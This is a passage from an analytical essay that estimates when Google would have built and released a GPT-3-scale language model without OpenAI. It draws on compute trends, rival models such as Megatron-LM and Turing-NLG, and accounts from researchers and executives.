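Google trained Meena in December 2019, 30 months after the transformer paper, so compute doubled about every 2.5 months between the two. GPT-3 needed 2.8 times as much compute as Meena, which is another 1.5 doublings, or just under four months. By this calculation, Google would have trained a GPT-3-sized model in about April 2020, a month before OpenAI published GPT-3.

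The trend fails as soon as we compare it with what Google did next.

| Google run | Date | Compute if the trend had continued (FLOP) | Actual compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | April 2020 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Switch Transformer | October 2020 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 8.2 × 10^22 |
| LaMDA | By September 2021 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^23 |

GShard and Switch Transformer were both trained with less compute than Meena, and each used under 5 percent of what the trend predicted. LaMDA used more compute than GPT-3, but only about a hundredth of what the trend predicted, and by then Google already knew about GPT-3.

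Nearly all the growth came from giving one team more chips for longer, which helps explain why the trend broke. The larger transformer trained on 8 GPUs for three and a half days, or 28 chip-days. Meena used 1,024 chips for 30 days, or 30,720 chip-days, about 1,100 times as many. Each chip was only about 4.4 times faster.

A company can quickly increase the computing power it gives one team until that team has an entire pod for a month, after which further increases get expensive. To stay on the trend in October 2020, Google would have had to give one team about 16 pods for a month. GPT-3 needed far less, roughly one pod for three months, so Google had enough chips to train a model like it. But someone at Google still had to decide to use them that way, and the trend in its earlier decisions is weak evidence of what it would have decided next.

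The projected date also depends on the starting point. Google's 2016 language model used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, already more than the transformer. If the trend starts there, compute doubles every five months and Google reaches GPT-3's scale in the summer of 2020 instead of the spring. Neither calculation accounts for what the models were for. The training runs on the trend line produced a translator, a chatbot and, in the second calculation, a model of isolated sentences, so even if the trend had held, the next run could have produced another translator.

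### Were large models coming anyway?

The case that Google was heading toward GPT-scale models without OpenAI relies on NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both built large language models though neither was known for a grand theory about scale and intelligence. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA. Microsoft announced its 17-billion-parameter model, Turing-NLG, in February 2020, explaining that it followed the trend that "larger natural language models lead to better results".

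Other companies also had reasons to build larger models. NVIDIA sells GPUs, so it had an interest in showing that they could train big models, and Microsoft had its DeepSpeed training software to demonstrate. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars, little enough for a large company to build a similar model just to beat the previous record. Companies could also have reached its size in several smaller steps, without anyone committing to a model that large from the start. Microsoft said in February 2020 that DeepSpeed could train models of 100 billion parameters, and it seems likely that someone would eventually have tried.

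This is the best argument that OpenAI changed little except the date, but it's weaker than it looks because neither model was independent of OpenAI. Shoeybi and colleagues described theirs as "similar to GPT-2" and trained it partly on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. They also trained a 3.9-billion-parameter model similar to BERT. Without GPT-2, NVIDIA could have demonstrated its software with that model alone.

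Microsoft had even closer ties to OpenAI. According to Latent Space, a demonstration of GPT-2 led to Microsoft's first investment in the company, worth $1 billion. Microsoft invested in 2019, months before it announced Turing-NLG. Its interest in training models of 100 billion parameters may have come partly from OpenAI's plans.

Counting parameters also makes the NVIDIA model look closer to GPT-3 than it was. Shoeybi and colleagues trained on 512 texts of 1,024 tokens at each of 300,000 steps, or about 157 billion tokens. By the usual rule, training took

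6 × (8.3 × 10^9) × (157 × 10^9) ≈ 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is 2.5 percent of GPT-3's compute and 7 percent of Meena's. They reported record scores for predicting Wikipedia text and for guessing the last word of a passage. Those are tests of how well a model predicts text, and a company could have gone on improving such scores for some time without discovering what a few examples in the prompt could do.

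The size of the largest dense model is another trend to extrapolate, though OpenAI clearly influenced it. That size rose from 1.5 billion parameters with GPT-2 in February 2019 to 17 billion with Turing-NLG a year later, doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, it would have reached 175 billion in about January 2021.

But Google had trained a left-to-right model with 4.9 billion parameters in November 2018, before GPT-2. If we start the trend from that model, the record size doubled only every 8.4 months and would have reached 175 billion parameters in about June 2022. Both trend lines end at Turing-NLG, which might not have existed without OpenAI, so even the later date may be too early.

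The view that large models were coming anyway would be weaker if no company except OpenAI was preparing a much larger dense model in early 2020. GPT-3 appeared only three months after Turing-NLG, so we can't tell from published models whether the record for model size would soon have risen again without it. As far as anyone has reported, Google had no such plan. This is only slight evidence against the view, since companies rarely announce the plans they drop.

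### Did it take a believer?

Gwern thought Google Brain had everything it needed except conviction. If so, a model like GPT-3 could have been delayed for years without a company willing to bet on scale.

*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay written by a former DeepMind researcher soon after ChatGPT's release, explains how a capable lab could have missed the chance to build GPT-3. DeepMind's famous projects had clear goals, such as winning at Go or predicting the shapes of proteins, but GPT-3 had no such goal. Nobody knew in advance how long the model would have to train before the result counted as a success, and in 2019 it wasn't clear that better prediction of internet text would lead to anything remarkable.

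Academic habits were another cause, according to the essay. Conference reviewers often reject papers about engineering for lacking novelty, so a lab that values conference papers has little reason to spend heavily on a larger version of a known design. Consistent with this, Luan said he pushed OpenAI to choose big scientific outcomes and reach them "whether or not you care about novelty".

The point about novelty doesn't apply very well to Google Brain, because its researchers published plenty of engineering, including Mesh TensorFlow, GPipe and GShard. The point about goals applies better, because most of Brain's large projects had a score to aim for, such as SuperGLUE for T5, conversation ratings for Meena and translation quality for GShard. Perplexity could have been the target for a general text model, as it was for Brain's 2016 model, but by 2019 a lower perplexity on web text would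 have been hard to present as an achievement in itself.

The history of image recognition also gives this position some support. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed the field in 2012, was trained on two graphics cards made for video games, and its basic design dated from the 1980s. Many companies and universities could have afforded the experiment earlier, but hardly any tried anything like it. So even though Google could easily pay for a model like GPT-3, it wasn't necessarily about to build one.

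However, the longer Google waited, the less conviction it would have needed to train a GPT-scale model. Before AlexNet in 2012, researchers who wanted a larger neural network had few successes to cite. By 2019 they could cite AlexNet, AlphaGo, BERT and T5. Training was also getting faster. At the speed LaMDA's team later reached, one pod could have done GPT-3's computation in about 51 days instead of 84.

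The clearest evidence against this position would be a large general text model that people with no connection to OpenAI began before GPT-3 became public. DeepMind's early work comes close, but Irving had just joined from OpenAI. Meena's team had no such connection and wanted a bigger model, but only for conversation.

A belief in scale probably mattered less than a belief in general text prediction. More people at Google wanted bigger models than thought a bigger model would be useful if it was not built for a particular task.

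### Models that nobody sees

Google might also have built such a model and used it where the public would hardly notice. Microsoft seemed to be moving toward this with Turing-NLG, which it offered only as a private demonstration. VentureBeat's *Microsoft trains world's largest Transformer language model* quotes a company researcher on the model's intended uses, including summarizing documents and emails, helping people write in Microsoft Office and answering questions about a document.

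Google had already used BERT to improve Search and large models to improve translation. A model that writes text can also improve many existing products, for example by suggesting the next sentence of an email or shortening a long page. In this scenario, Google's customers would have used a GPT-scale model every day and thought of it as better autocomplete. Google would have had little reason to offer the model itself to the public, since a chatbot would have earned much less than search advertising. Engineers might have known about few-shot prompting for years and treated it as a handy trick.

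A more extreme scenario removes DeepMind, Anthropic and all worry in the industry about superhuman AI, as well as OpenAI. Investment then grows slowly, cloud companies sell language models like any other software service, and models with the compute of GPT-3.5 arrive only in about 2025. We can't use that delay to estimate how long Google would have taken without OpenAI, because the scenario also removes DeepMind, which was already part of Google when OpenAI began.

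Gopher supports the milder version, because DeepMind kept it private for a year. The main evidence against Google's models staying hidden inside its products for a long time is that Google could keep LaMDA private but couldn't stop De Freitas and Shazeer from leaving to release chatbots of their own. Google had also published most of the methods, so an outsider with enough money could have followed the papers. For the models to stay hidden, investors would have had to turn down people like Shazeer. That's easier to imagine without GPT-3, because founders would have had no famous example to show investors, but Shazeer had a better record than almost anyone in the field.

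### If Sutskever had stayed at Google

Evidence about this history is thin. It consists mostly of two people's recollections.

Brin counted Sutskever among "our people". Luan gave Sutskever much of the credit for OpenAI's early conviction, recalling that he constantly insisted data centers would one day cover the world. If Sutskever had stayed at Google, he and Shazeer would both have been arguing for larger models there.

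Luan thought that would have been plenty. While OpenAI was training GPT-3, he woke up worried every day that Shazeer's decoder-only transformer would get there first. He later said that if Google had just given Shazeer half of its TPUs, "they would have destroyed us". He knew OpenAI's work very well, and he evidently thought Google could win and might be trying to. But when he moved to Google and saw how Brain shared out its chips, he discovered that he had overestimated its progress.

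That discovery is also the main reason to doubt that one more believer would have changed things. Luan said that a research leader has to move computers and people toward whatever is working and wind down some of the rest, and that "that muscle did not exist during my time at Google". Sutskever could help decide what all of OpenAI worked on because he was a founder, whereas at Google he would have been one of many senior researchers, asking for chips alongside Shazeer.

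Sutskever might not have started with language either. In its early years OpenAI worked heavily on reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and its largest project of that kind was a system that played the video game Dota. Luan recalled that the Dota effort was "going pretty hard" when he joined. He also said that OpenAI believed in scale early on, but that only results made it clear that this was where it had to go. If Sutskever had stayed at Google, he could have spent 2017 and 2018 on games, as DeepMind did.

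Still, Sutskever wouldn't have had to change the whole company, because Meena's compute would have been enough to train a general decoder about a third of GPT-3's size. He had already worked with Quoc Le, who joined the Meena project. If the two of them and Shazeer had persuaded one team to train a model on web text with about as much compute as Meena used, Google could have had striking results from prompting in early 2020. A larger run would then have been much easier to justify. Google could have done this without changing how it allocated chips, but only if several people had wanted the same thing at the right time.

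### The likeliest path and its dates

Without OpenAI, Google would probably have continued its own projects, training larger mixtures of experts for translation and better versions of BERT and T5 for tasks with labelled data. Its first dense model trained with as much compute as GPT-3 would most likely have been a chatbot.

Meena's team already planned to keep lowering perplexity, but a much larger Meena would have needed more text than its filtered conversations provided. The obvious addition was web pages, which Google already had in C4. The result would have resembled LaMDA, a general text model built for chat.

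The date ranges below are judgements, each meant to have about an 80 percent chance of being right. They cover Google Brain and its neighbouring teams but not DeepMind, which would probably have been earlier if OpenAI had merely stopped publishing.

| Event at Google | OpenAI stops publishing after the scaling laws | Nobody founds OpenAI, and its researchers scatter | Nobody founds OpenAI, and Sutskever stays at Google |
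|---|---|---|---|
| Training a dense GPT-3-sized model | mid-2021 to end of 2022 | 2022 to 2024 | 2020 to 2023 |
| Noticing few-shot prompting | mid-2021 to early 2023 | 2022 to 2025 | 2020 to 2024 |
| Releasing such a model to the public | 2023 to 2025 | 2024 to 2027 | 2022 to 2026 |

The training dates in the first column are based on LaMDA, which Google had trained by the summer of 2021 with GPT-3 as an example to follow. Without that example, the team might have started with a smaller model and trained a larger one later. Adding a delay of between one month and a year and a half, as Cottier's interval suggests, gives roughly the range in the table.

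If OpenAI's researchers had scattered, Google would also have lacked GPT-2 and the scaling laws, and Microsoft and NVIDIA would have had less reason to build large left-to-right models. That could easily have added another year to the delay. A delay much longer than the table shows is hard to justify, because chips kept improving and Google's own teams kept finding that larger models performed better.

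The range of dates is widest for the scenario in which Sutskever stays at Google, because he might have made an enormous difference or almost none. For the earliest date, a small group would have had to win an argument inside Google in 2019. The latest date assumes that Google would have treated him as it treated Shazeer and built a large chatbot a year or two after LaMDA's actual date.

In a world with GPT-2, few-shot prompting would probably have followed quickly. Google's researchers had read about prompting, and somebody with access to a much larger decoder would have tried it within weeks. Adding a few examples to the prompt is a small step from there.

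Without GPT-2, Google's researchers might have taken longer to notice that a language model could follow instructions and examples. Google's Wikipedia team had not followed up the unexpected ability it noticed in 2018. A team building a chatbot would also have judged it by its conversation, and might have fine-tuned it straight away. But people give chatbots instructions and examples when they talk to them, and with thousands of Google employees trying one out, someone would very likely have noticed the ability within a year or so.

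The release date is the hardest to estimate. Pichai's claim that Google was probably a few months from launching its chatbot implies a release in 2023 even without ChatGPT. But NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* also quotes him as saying that he was excited when ChatGPT came out, because he "knew the window had shifted". He thought people would not have been okay with Google releasing its chatbot in its state at the time. If OpenAI's release made the public more tolerant of flawed chatbots, then without OpenAI, Google would have had to wait until something else did that or until its own chatbot was much better.

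Pichai compared the episode to 2006, when Google was working on video search and YouTube "came out of nowhere". Without OpenAI, Google's wait might have ended similarly, with a small company that had less to lose releasing a chatbot, people liking it despite its mistakes, and Google hurrying to follow. The most likely company was the one De Freitas and Shazeer founded after Google wouldn't release their chatbot.
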